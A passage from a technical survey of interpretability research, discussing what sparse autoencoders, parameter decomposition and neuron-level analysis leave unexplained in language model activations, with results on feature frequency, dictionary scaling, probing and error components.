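The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but so many of them died that it reaches concepts only about 12 times rarer. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for the three SAEs roughly coincided. They inferred that a concept found once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live latents. By the same rule, the feature that occurs once in a hundred million tokens would need around a hundred million.

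Zipf's law may explain the rule. It says that the nth most common item in a collection tends to be about 1/n as frequent as the most common one. If a dictionary learns the N most common features and their frequencies follow Zipf's law, the rarest feature it learns has a frequency proportional to 1/N. Templeton and colleagues call this connection speculative.

### Does every coffee shop need a feature?

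Olah's estimate assumes that each thing Claude knows about has its own feature, which may be wrong. Templeton and colleagues point out that a few common features can together specify a rare concept. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State together pick out New York City. A thousand features taken five at a time give about 8 trillion combinations, so a model could represent every coffee shop in the world without a dedicated feature for any of them.

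The borough test has the same weakness, because a missing latent doesn't show that the reconstruction has lost the borough. The borough may still be represented by a combination of latents that the researchers did not look for, or by a latent too weak to be among the top five. Olah's factor of a hundred is therefore better read as an estimate of how many specific things have no separate latent in the dictionary. We don't know how many features the model uses to represent those things. Templeton and colleagues gave no estimate of the model's total number of features, although they thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of it.

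### How much the missing features add up to

Rare features that each matter little can still matter a lot together. How much depends on how quickly frequency falls with rank. Suppose a model has 1.3 billion equally strong features and a dictionary contains the 13 million most common. If frequencies follow Zipf's law exactly, the missing features account for about 21 percent of all feature activations. If frequencies fall as 1/rank^1.5 instead, the missing features account for about 0.02 percent.

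The two kinds of dark matter are closely related in the first case and almost unrelated in the second. For comparison, in the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted for Gemma, missing features account for about 3 percent of the variance when the dictionary has a million latents.

Michaud and colleagues measured how often the latents in two Gemma Scope SAEs are active. Between the 100th and the 10,000th most active latent, frequency fell more slowly than Zipf's law predicts, with exponents of 0.74 and 0.57 instead of 1. This is only weak evidence of a heavy tail, because latents are not the same as features and the frequencies of the first 10,000 are a poor guide to that of the billionth.

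### The price of reaching further

The compute needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps. If an SAE has to encounter a feature a fixed number of times to learn it, then reaching features that are ten times rarer takes ten times as many latents and ten times as much data, and so a hundred times as much compute. Covering Olah's extra factor of a hundred would take 10,000 times as much. Templeton and colleagues expected that finding all the features in all layers of Sonnet would take much more compute than training Sonnet did, and concluded that the field needed far more efficient algorithms.

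Vafaii and colleagues offer one such algorithm, which rescales each update to offset the feature's rarity so that, under idealized conditions, it learns rare and common features at the same rate. It also infers which latents are active by repeated refinement instead of a single pass through an encoder. On Gemma 2 2B, they trained a dictionary of 524,000 latents and tested how well a single latent could identify a concept, averaged over 113 classification tasks. After about 6 million training tokens, the dictionary matched a Gemma Scope SAE of the same width trained on 8 billion.

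This result mostly isn't evidence about rare features, although it looks like the gain in efficiency that Olah hoped for. An existing type of SAE that Vafaii and colleagues trained on 50 million tokens scored 0.774, almost the same as Gemma Scope's 0.7735, so this test never required billions of tokens. The new method went on to reach 0.789. But a feature that occurs once in a hundred million tokens will probably not appear in 6 million. A better algorithm can learn more from each occurrence, but researchers still have to find text in which the feature occurs.

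### Does the order hold up?

Several later studies tested or assumed that dictionaries learn features in order of frequency. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. If larger dictionaries keep the most common features and add rarer ones, the latents of a small SAE should reappear in all the larger ones. About 70 percent of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs did, and the more common features were more likely to reappear.

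Peng and colleagues found that larger SAEs had about as many broad features as smaller ones, plus a longer tail of specific ones. This counts against the view that larger dictionaries mainly split common features into finer ones, though such splitting does occur. In Sonnet, one San Francisco latent in the smallest SAE became two in the next and eleven in the largest. But Peng and colleagues' largest dictionary has only 1/256 as many latents as Sonnet's largest, and they studied embedding models, which may differ from models that predict the next token.

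*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) assumes that an SAE with 4,096 latents learns roughly the 4,096 most frequent features of an artificial dataset. That number may be too high, even if SAEs do favor frequent features. In a different artificial test that Shi and colleagues review, two types of SAE had as many latents as there were features but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of them, almost all among the most frequent.

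Michaud and colleagues describe another way an SAE can find fewer features than it has latents. It may keep assigning latents to a curved feature, such as the circle for days of the week. If that feature is very common, representing it slightly better can reduce the loss more than assigning a first latent to a rare feature. In one simulation where the most common feature was curved and all the others were simple, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

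Whether latents crowd onto curved features in real SAEs is unresolved, but the evidence leans against it. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial curved features whose strength also varied, as Olah expects of real ones, and the SAEs stopped benefiting from more latents after about two per dimension. Latents crowded onto one curved feature should also point in nearly the same direction as their neighbours, but very few latents in Gemma Scope did. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 such latents, and in the one the researchers examined closely, the near-duplicates were dead.

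### Rare in general, common in its field

A feature's frequency depends on the dataset. Suppose clinical text makes up one token in a thousand of a general dataset, and a certain diagnosis comes up once in 100,000 tokens of clinical text. In the general dataset, it comes up once in 100 million tokens. By the rule from Sonnet, a dictionary trained on the general dataset would need around 100 million live latents to include it, while one trained only on clinical text would need around 100,000.

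This assumes that a feature's frequency in the SAE's training data matters, rather than its frequency in the model's. Templeton and colleagues could not separate the two, because they trained their SAEs on a mixture very similar to Sonnet's training data. Peng and colleagues kept each model fixed and changed only the SAE's data. Between 26 and 59 percent of the directions matched, depending on the pair of datasets, and features that were prevalent in both datasets were more likely to match. Random starting points also make SAEs differ, so the data can't account for every mismatch, but it clearly has an effect. This is also why SAEs trained only on medical text could explain up to 20 percent more variance in *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025).

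Specializing helps with features that are rare in general text but common within a field, and helps less with features that are also rare within the field. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) notes that ordinary training on a field's text still favours the field's most frequent concepts. A finding that appears in only one clinical paper might occur once in a hundred million tokens of clinical text and once in a hundred billion tokens overall. A clinical dictionary would still need around a hundred million live latents to include it, about eight times as many as the largest dictionary for Sonnet had.

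## Methods that aim to leave less unexplained

Training a larger dictionary reduces the error slowly and takes a lot of compute, so researchers have tried other ways to explain more of a network. Some remove the dominant direction before training, or use cross-layer transcoders to shorten the paths through a circuit graph. Others keep the SAE but change how it selects latents or the text they train it on. Still others decompose the network's weights instead of its activations, or study the neurons directly without learning a dictionary.

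### A better encoder and help from earlier layers

An SAE's encoder selects all the active latents in a single step. Gradient pursuit is slower and adds them one at a time. At each step, it adds the latent whose direction best matches the part of the activation not yet reconstructed, then readjusts the strengths of all the latents chosen so far. Researchers can apply it to an existing SAE's dictionary without retraining, which is known as inference-time optimization.

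Engels and colleagues used this slower search and reduced total FVU by only 3 to 5 percent. They suspect that it mainly corrects easy linear errors, such as strengths that the encoder sets too low, which would explain why the nonlinear part hardly changed.

They also tried to predict the error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from other parts of the network. The activation there is the sum of the previous layer's activation, an attention output and an MLP output, and Gemma Scope includes SAEs for all three. If the previous layer's SAE has a latent for a feature that the layer 20 SAE lacks, its output contains information about the layer 20 SAE's error. Linear maps from the SAE outputs predicted 6 to 10 percent of the total error and 4 to 14 percent of its nonlinear part.

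Predicting errors from earlier latents could help with circuit graphs, where no arrows lead into an error node. If those latents predict a tenth of an error, researchers can trace that tenth further back, but the other nine tenths remain unexplained. Engels and colleagues tested the idea on only one layer of one model.

The layer-20 SAE's own output predicted 50 percent of the nonlinear error, which looks much better, but Engels and colleagues warn that this figure may mislead. With B as the linear map from the activation to the error, rearranging the definition of the nonlinear error gives

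SAE(x) = (x − Bx) − nonlinear error

The SAE's output therefore always contains the nonlinear error with its sign reversed. If, in one dimension, the nonlinear error were random noise with the same variance as x − Bx, the SAE's output would still predict half of the noise's variance, even though noise has no structure to explain.

### Dictionaries for a single field

O'Neill and colleagues kept the usual SAE design but changed the training text to about 195,000 medical questions with answers. They trained SAEs with 16,000 to about a million latents on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. These SAEs explained 15 to 20 percent more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs at every level of sparsity, and replacing the model's activations with their reconstructions harmed its predictions less. Training used 49 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for the larger Gemma Scope SAEs.

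The latents also became more specific. O'Neill and colleagues list latents that respond to infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and the hair cells of the ear. By contrast, their examples from Gemma Scope include latents for the word "often" and for the articles "a" and "an". But one of the medical latents responds to "lapse" in "prolapse", whether the text is about a heart valve or a uterus. It may represent a string of letters rather than a clinical concept, which would make the contrast less sharp.

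About 94 percent of the questions come from one collection of medical entrance exams, and O'Neill and colleagues formatted all the questions the same way so that the SAE would not use latents to represent layout. The gain therefore applies mainly to exam questions and could be smaller on hospital notes or research papers.

They then split the remaining error with the method of Engels and colleagues. A linear map predicted less of the medical SAEs' error than of Gemma Scope's, but the nonlinear part made up a larger share of the activation's variance. Here is an invented example with the same pattern:

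| SAE | Linear error | Nonlinear error | Total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Medical | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The medical SAE's total error is much smaller because its linear error has fallen sharply, even though its nonlinear error has risen slightly. Enlarging a dictionary also reduces mainly the linear error. In both cases, the most likely explanation is that the SAE has learned features it previously lacked. O'Neill and colleagues describe the nonlinear error as smaller, but the nonlinear FVU they report is higher.

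They also conclude that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features a field requires, which goes beyond their evidence. A disease that appears in one of 195,000 questions contributes almost nothing to the variance, so an SAE could miss it and still have very little linear error.

Muhamed and colleagues designed their specialized SAEs with such rare concepts in mind. They start from a small set of texts about the subject and use a search system to retrieve similar ones for training. They also replace the ordinary average loss with a tilted one:

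tilted loss = (1/t) × log(mean of exp(t × loss))

When t is close to zero, this is nearly the ordinary average. As t grows, tokens with large errors count for more. Suppose an SAE has a squared error of 9 on one token in a thousand and 0.1 on all the others. Under the ordinary average, the rare token gets a thousandth of the weight. With t = 1, each token's weight is proportional to exp(loss), and the rare token gets about 88 percent of it.

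Muhamed and colleagues report that their SAEs capture rare concepts in a subject better than general SAEs do. A drawback of the tilted loss is that it gives more weight to every badly reconstructed token, whatever the reason for the error. Engels and colleagues found that much of the error on hard tokens stays the same as dictionaries grow. A tilted loss would give those tokens the most weight too, even where no missing feature explains the error.

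The training text can also determine whether an SAE learns a particular feature. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text had no features for refusing a request, while SAEs trained on chat data did. This limits the use of specialized SAEs for discovering what a model knows, because researchers have to choose the right text before they know what they are looking for. The method is much more useful to someone who already suspects that a model knows something new about medicine, for example, than to someone who has no idea where its new knowledge might be.

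### Splitting up the weights

SAEs and transcoders are separate networks trained to imitate some of the original network's activity, while parameter decomposition splits the original network's weights into parts. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) requires that the parts add up to the original weights, that as few of them as possible be necessary on any given input, and that each be as simple as possible.

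An earlier method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), used gradients to estimate which parts matter on each input. According to Goodfire, an interpretability company that now pursues this line of research, APD was too sensitive to its training settings and required too much compute to scale up. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) instead tests this directly by removing random amounts of the supposedly unnecessary parts and checking whether the output changes. Researchers had applied SPD to toy models and to a single layer of GPT-2 small, but not to a complete language model.

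Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, took that step with adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It writes each weight matrix W as

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term UVᵀ is a subcomponent. It takes the dot product of the incoming activation with V and outputs U scaled by the result. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

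Δ is the original matrix W minus the sum of the learned subcomponents. Adding Δ to the subcomponents therefore always gives W, however poor the subcomponents are, just as a local replacement model always matches the original model once it includes the error nodes. Training has to keep Δ small and make the model work without it.

A second network takes the model's activations as input and assigns each subcomponent an importance between 0 and 1 at each token. It should be possible to remove a subcomponent with importance 0, fully or partly, without changing the model's output, but one with importance 1 has to stay. Training penalizes high importance, so that each token needs few subcomponents, and further penalizes subcomponents that are important on many tokens.

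This has to hold for every combination of removals. Suppose the correct weight is 3 and a decomposition writes it as 3 + 5 − 5. Removing both of the last two parts leaves 3, so they look unnecessary, but removing only one leaves −2 or 8. VPD must either treat both as important or find a decomposition that doesn't contain them.

Testing all combinations also rules out decompositions that are only lookup tables. Somebody could invent a separate set of weights for every training input, call each set a component and put the difference from the true weights into one last component. Each input would then need only one component and the output would be perfect, but the components would have no relation to how the network works. Such a decomposition would fail as soon as some of the other components were left switched on.

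There are too many combinations to try all of them, so VPD samples some at random and searches for others that do as much damage as possible. This search is the main change from SPD and gives the method its name.

### What the unimportant parts can do

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use after training. On average, 205 subcomponents had an importance above zero at each token. They did not decompose the table that converts between tokens and vectors, which holds more than half the model's parameters.

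The table shows how well the model predicted text with different subcomponents in place, always without Δ. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model had reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, with the less important ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
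| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The second row shows that Δ matters little. Nearly all of the loss comes from dropping subcomponents that the method had labelled unimportant. Someone who reads only the 205 or so important ones is studying a model that predicts about as well as the original did 12 percent of the way through training. The figure for the GPT-4 SAE was 10 percent, but that SAE replaced only one layer, while VPD covers almost the whole model. The two models also differ too much in size and training for the comparison to tell us much.

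In a more severe, adversarial test, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging way to weaken the unimportant subcomponents and measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80, and 40.2 after 320. If the original model were certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.83 would mean that the altered model gives that token a probability of 44 percent. At 3.8 the probability would be about 2 percent, and at 40.2 it would be practically zero.

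So the weights add up exactly, but the unexplained part has moved into the subcomponents labelled unimportant, and removing the right combination of these can still wreck the output. It is unclear how much this matters. A long search finds combinations that nobody would choose by accident, and it can add up tiny amounts of interference from circuits that play almost no part on a given input. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore think complete robustness would be too strict a requirement, and suggest instead requiring robustness to the removals people might want to make, though they expect that much more robustness is achievable.

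A decomposition must be somewhat robust for its explanations to be combined. If one set of subcomponents explains the model's behaviour on one sentence and another set explains it on a second, then a model with both sets should handle both sentences. Otherwise, the explanations cannot be combined into an account of the model. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know whether their decomposition is robust enough for this.

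One of their examples shows how much a short explanation can leave out. After the text "< u , v", the model gives a closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Keeping only the subcomponents needed when everything else is removed produced a graph of 14. This graph predicts the bracket correctly when everything else is removed, but fails completely under adversarial removal. For a bracket two tokens earlier, right after "< u", pruning with the adversarial test left 162 subcomponents. The small graph still identified subcomponents that the model relies on, because removing two of its MLP subcomponents from the full model reduced the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.046.

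VPD also makes progress on attention, which the replacement models for Claude 3.5 Haiku held fixed. Bushnaq and colleagues found subcomponents that spread across several attention heads and together determine which positions the model attends to. One pair detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Their graphs still show only how strongly one subcomponent influences another, and nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

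At the same number of active units, VPD's advantage over transcoders depends on the training objectives. VPD raised the loss less when each method used its usual objective. This advantage disappeared when the methods used matching objectives, though VPD was more robust than transcoders to tests that differed from the training objective.

### Reading neurons without a dictionary

In the October 2026 essay on "already clean" networks, Cammarata argues that researchers should study neurons directly. Neurons are part of the network, so studying them introduces no reconstruction error, and a learned dictionary would only add error.

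Cammarata trained improved versions of the image network InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller networks' neurons were coarser but still coherent. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, where a large one has several for different kinds of car. The essay argues mainly against the belief that networks mix unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons, which implies that smaller networks should mix more.

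Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread across neurons for dogs. Cammarata and Olah had thought this stored the car feature for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads this combination of neurons, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

In language models, many neurons that seem mixed have grown from one concept into related ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Language-model neurons can push in a positive or a negative direction, and Cammarata counts these two poles separately. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of poles had one main job, 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these percentages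 are rough and depend heavily on how many weak activations one counts. When Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in a one-layer model for interpretability in 2023, the median score was 0 out of 14.

Disproving superposition would not show that each neuron responds to only one feature. Shi and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to several features even when the features' directions don't overlap. Suppose two features, f and g, share two neurons, and the first neuron computes f + g while the second computes f − g. The features' directions are at right angles and a linear map recovers both features perfectly, but each neuron responds to both. Showing that neurons respond to single features therefore requires evidence from the neurons of trained models.

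*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, examines the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in the model consists of many smaller blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of expert-neuron activations to zero on each forward pass raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the others.

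AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. Using the description, a judge model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is fairly easy for a neuron that responds to a specific subject, since random text will rarely mention that subject. In a harder test, the judge predicted the neuron's activity token by token where it fired strongly, and the predictions repaired 73 percent of the restorable damage from switching the neuron off.

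### How many neurons, and on which text?

The pruning result's figure of 8 percent understates how many neurons someone would need to understand, because it omits a shared expert that processes every token. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts but left the shared expert unpruned. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that their rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons when the shared expert is included. It also reports that ranking all the neurons together achieves the same loss with 12 percent.

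The group also measured 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters to find how many neurons each must keep to stay within a 2.9 percent rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed on each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number of neurons to interpret also rose with size in the three other families they tested that don't use a mixture-of-experts design.

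Expert neurons may look clean partly because of the router. If an expert receives only tokens of a certain kind, its neurons will look selective when measured only on those tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not yet tried this on the model Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends less on the token.

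In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, posted four days after the companion paper, the LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) asked which prompts and documents the results came from. People want interpretability partly to anticipate a model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where a method that works on familiar text might fail. The post suggests testing methods on nonsense, system prompts, jailbreaks, rare tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. A good explanation should also tell us more about the model's behaviour than we could guess by reading the prompt.

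The post identifies a gap, but it reports no experiments and so doesn't show that the neuron results fail there. The worry is still reasonable, because the replacement model for Haiku did worst on a prompt with scrambled letters, where error nodes dominated the graph. A graph built from neurons has no error nodes, but an unusual prompt could make the neurons fire in ways their descriptions don't cover, or spread the computation over many weak activations.

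### Where the gaps would be

When neurons are the units, the unexplained part is what their descriptions miss. Even for strong activations, the simulated neurons failed to repair 27 percent of the restorable damage. Tigges and colleagues also describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role involving tornadoes. A description written from typical examples could easily miss that role, just as a dictionary misses a rare feature.

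The weak activations that Tigges and colleagues removed could also matter on particular tokens. If a model's loss is 2.0, a 2.9 percent rise adds 0.058 on average. That increase could reflect slightly worse predictions on every token, or it could come entirely from one token in a hundred, with the loss on that token rising by 5.8 and making the correct token about 330 times less likely. Nobody has shown that rare knowledge is concentrated in weak activations, but the average doesn't rule it out.

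Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, which supports the view that individual neurons are readable. But they usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, so its description alone doesn't state either fact. The neurons involved in a fact generally represent concepts related to it, which helps researchers who already know the fact. To find an unknown fact, researchers would have to work out what many such neurons mean together.

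## What the residual carries, and what good reconstruction can still miss

Researchers need an independent record of what an activation contains to find out what a decomposition loses. Nobody has a complete list of a model's features for ordinary text. Board games come closer to providing such a record, because the moves played so far determine where every piece stands. Labelled texts and artificial activations also allow partial checks.

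### Chess positions as an answer key

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 SAEs on each of two small transformers. One transformer had learned from 16 million human chess games and the other from 20 million randomly played games of Othello. Both received only lists of moves, but a linear probe can recover the board position from their activations. A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of an activation's entries, using weights learned from labelled examples, such as positions with and without a white knight on f3.

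The researchers scored the SAEs in two ways. Both use F1, a number between 0 and 1 that combines precision (the fraction of a latent's activations that are correct) with recall (the fraction of true cases in which the latent is active).

Coverage takes the single latent that best detects each of the 768 combinations of a chess piece and a square, then averages the F1 scores. Board reconstruction uses 1,000 games to find every latent that is at least 95 percent precise for some piece on some square. On 1,000 new games, it predicts that piece on that square whenever any such latent is active. The table gives the best scores.

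| What the researchers read | Chess coverage | Chess board reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on an untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the full activation | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Coverage can be low even if the latents together encode the whole board. Suppose three latents each fire for a knight on f3 in a different kind of position, covering a third of the cases each, with no false positives. Each has an F1 of 0.5, so coverage for this knight is 0.5. But at least one latent fires for every knight on f3, so board reconstruction is perfect. The gap between 0.48 and 0.98 therefore mostly measures how well single latents match the concepts that the researchers chose.

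The gap between 0.85 and 0.98 is better evidence of lost information, and Karvonen and colleagues conclude from it that SAEs do not capture everything in the model's representations. But nobody tested the error vector, so the missing information could be in the error or in the latents in a form that the rule for reading them misses. That rule excludes any latent that is only 90 percent precise, while the probe could weight all 512 entries of the activation freely. The researchers warn that other ways of recovering the board might give qualitatively different results.

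The chess experiments also showed a weakness in the usual scores. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents did equally well on loss recovered at a given sparsity, but the larger ones did better on the board measures.

### Probes on latents and on raw activations

We can separate these two explanations by training a probe on all the latents together. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) did this for a model that predicts protein structure. In the main part of the network, a probe on the raw activations detected strands, a common structural element, with an F1 of 0.82, while the best single latent reached only 0.51. A probe on all the latents kept about 97 percent of the raw probe's F1 on such concepts, so most of the shortfall came from reading one latent at a time. In the part of the network that generates the structure, the probe on all the latents kept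 only about 82 percent, so the latents there probably lost more of the usable information.

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) found a similar gap for single latents in a physics model. A linear probe accurately predicted the size of the error in an estimate of a particle's direction, but no single latent passed the researchers' tests for this property.

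An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so it can't add information. *Position* (2025), a paper that recommends SAEs for discovering unknown concepts, gives this as a reason they do worse at detecting known ones. But a linear probe can't use all the information in an activation. In the earlier example x = f − g, an SAE with one latent for positive x and another for negative x recovers both rare features almost perfectly, which no linear probe can do. So latents could make a concept easier to detect even though they contain less information overall.

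In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for such an advantage in 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. Most of their experiments used the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they trained a probe on the latents, usually 16 or 128, whose average activity differed most between the two classes.

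They then imagined a practitioner who has five ordinary methods and picks whichever does best on validation data. Adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score, although the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks. SAE probes also did not meaningfully improve results when training examples were few, when one class was much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong.

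When Kantamneni and colleagues directly compared SAE probes with raw-activation probes, using only the last token for both, the SAE probes won on 2.2 percent of the datasets. Their share of wins rose to 19.6 percent when they used each latent's highest activity over the whole text, but fell to 8.7 percent when the raw-activation probes could use the whole text too. Other studies have reported better results for SAE probes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, argues that these results need not conflict, because the studies also differ in latents, classifiers and baselines.

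On the 113 tasks, probes on selected latents rarely beat probes on the full activation. We can't tell from this how much information the SAE destroyed, because a probe on 128 latents ignores thousands of others. Still, probes worked better with SAEs that allowed more active latents, while dictionary width hardly mattered. We would expect this if the limit on active latents discards information that a probe could use.

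Two cases show how a latent's definition can hurt or help classification. One latent identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) On French translations its AUC fell to 0.64, because the latent was not active on the French phrase. The other latent responded to ungrammatical text. On sentences whose grammar labels in a well-known dataset appeared to be wrong, it did better than an ordinary probe trained on that dataset. The SAE had learned this latent without labels, which probably protected it from the dataset's mistakes.

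How much a probe can recover also depends on where the error falls. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* compares pairs of SAEs trained on GPT-2 small. One SAE in each pair was trained in the usual way, to minimize squared error. Training for the other also penalized changes in what a newly fitted linear probe would predict from the reconstruction. The penalty reduced those changes by about 11 percent without increasing squared error, so ordinary training had discarded some readable information unnecessarily. Roughly a third of randomly chosen targets did not clearly benefit. In a separate test on a Pythia model, the penalty did not improve probes limited to a few latents.

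### Probing the error itself

Nobody appears to have trained probes for named concepts on the error vector. In the closest experiment, Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error, but they did not test for particular concepts.

A linear probe could find a concept in an SAE's error even if the latents were missing nothing, because SAEs tend to shrink their reconstructions, which leaves a small copy of the activation in the error. A better test of what the latents miss would train one probe on the latents and another on the latents plus the error, then measure how much better the second does on each concept.

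One theoretical result gives a reason to expect useful content in the error. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) considers an activation with two parts, a simple cue along one dictionary direction and a signal spread evenly over k other directions. A TopK SAE with K active latents keeps the cue if it is strong enough. But the share of the spread-out signal that it can capture is bounded by a quantity proportional to

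K × log(k) ÷ k

If K stays the same and k rises from 2,000 to 20,000, this bound falls by a factor of almost eight. So if a model represented a line of reasoning in this spread-out way, and a typical word such as "therefore" along a single direction, the latents would capture the word but most of the reasoning would be in the error. The proof assumes orthogonal dictionary directions and a perfectly even spread, but real signals may be less even.

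### A small component that changes the answer

A small error may still contain something the model needs. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 report from Anthropic, describes experiments in which a small part of a concept's representation had most of the effect on the model's answers.

The Jacobian lens is a tool that finds, for each token in the model's vocabulary, a direction in activation space that tends to make the model more likely to produce that token now or later. Each direction is averaged over a thousand prompts, so it captures a general tendency to produce the token rather than the token's role in one sentence.

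To represent each concept independently of the lens, they then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Tell me about" the concept, recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting concept vector into a sum of 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance.

In the main test, the researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before the model answered, they swapped its chosen concept for another, such as soccer for rugby, in either the lens part or the remainder alone. Swapping the lens part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the remainder. When they also prevented later layers from writing the new concept back into the lens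 directions, swapping the remainder had no effect.

The comparison used changes of equal length. The lens part has 6.5 percent of the variance, so at its natural size it is only about a quarter as long as the remainder, and the researchers had to enlarge it relative to the remainder. The 59 percent therefore measures how strongly the model responds to this kind of change, and the lens part might do less at its natural size. The test also favours the lens part because the researchers chose the lens directions for their effect on the model's output, then measured that output.

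A second test used prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must first identify the animal as a spider. Swapping the lens direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. For 90 prompts of this kind, the researchers obtained a vector for the intermediate concept from other prompts that implied it, and split it into a lens part and a remainder as before. The lens part held 10 to 15 percent of the variance. Swapping it produced the answer for the new concept on 61 percent of trials, compared with 28 percent for the remainder. The remainder's success rate fell to 6 percent when the researchers held the relevant lens directions at their original values.

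The part outside the lens directions matters for other tasks. In one example, researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the lens directions for "Spanish" and "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. So a component's importance depends on the task as well as on its size.

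These experiments didn't test SAE error, because the researchers split the vectors with directions for words rather than with a trained SAE. An SAE might reconstruct either part well or badly. But the experiments do show that a component with 6 percent of the variance can determine an answer. An SAE that leaves 20 percent of the variance unexplained could therefore lose such a component completely, or preserve it and lose something that hardly matters for the question. We can't tell which from an average relation between size and loss, like the one Engels and colleagues found.

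*ReSAE* (2026) trains each SAE only on the part of the activation that a linear map can't predict. In Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs explained less variance than ordinary ones, but the model predicted text better with them when the reconstructions replaced the activations at several layers at once.

### Equal scores with different directions

An SAE can also miss the model's features within the part of the activations it reconstructs. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* with artificial activations, each built from about 20 of 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space. They trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time, so a perfect solution was possible. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.8).

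In the more realistic version, the most common features were about 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest. Each of the four SAE types explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, while the TopK SAE recovered 43 percent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent, as expected from the frequency argument.

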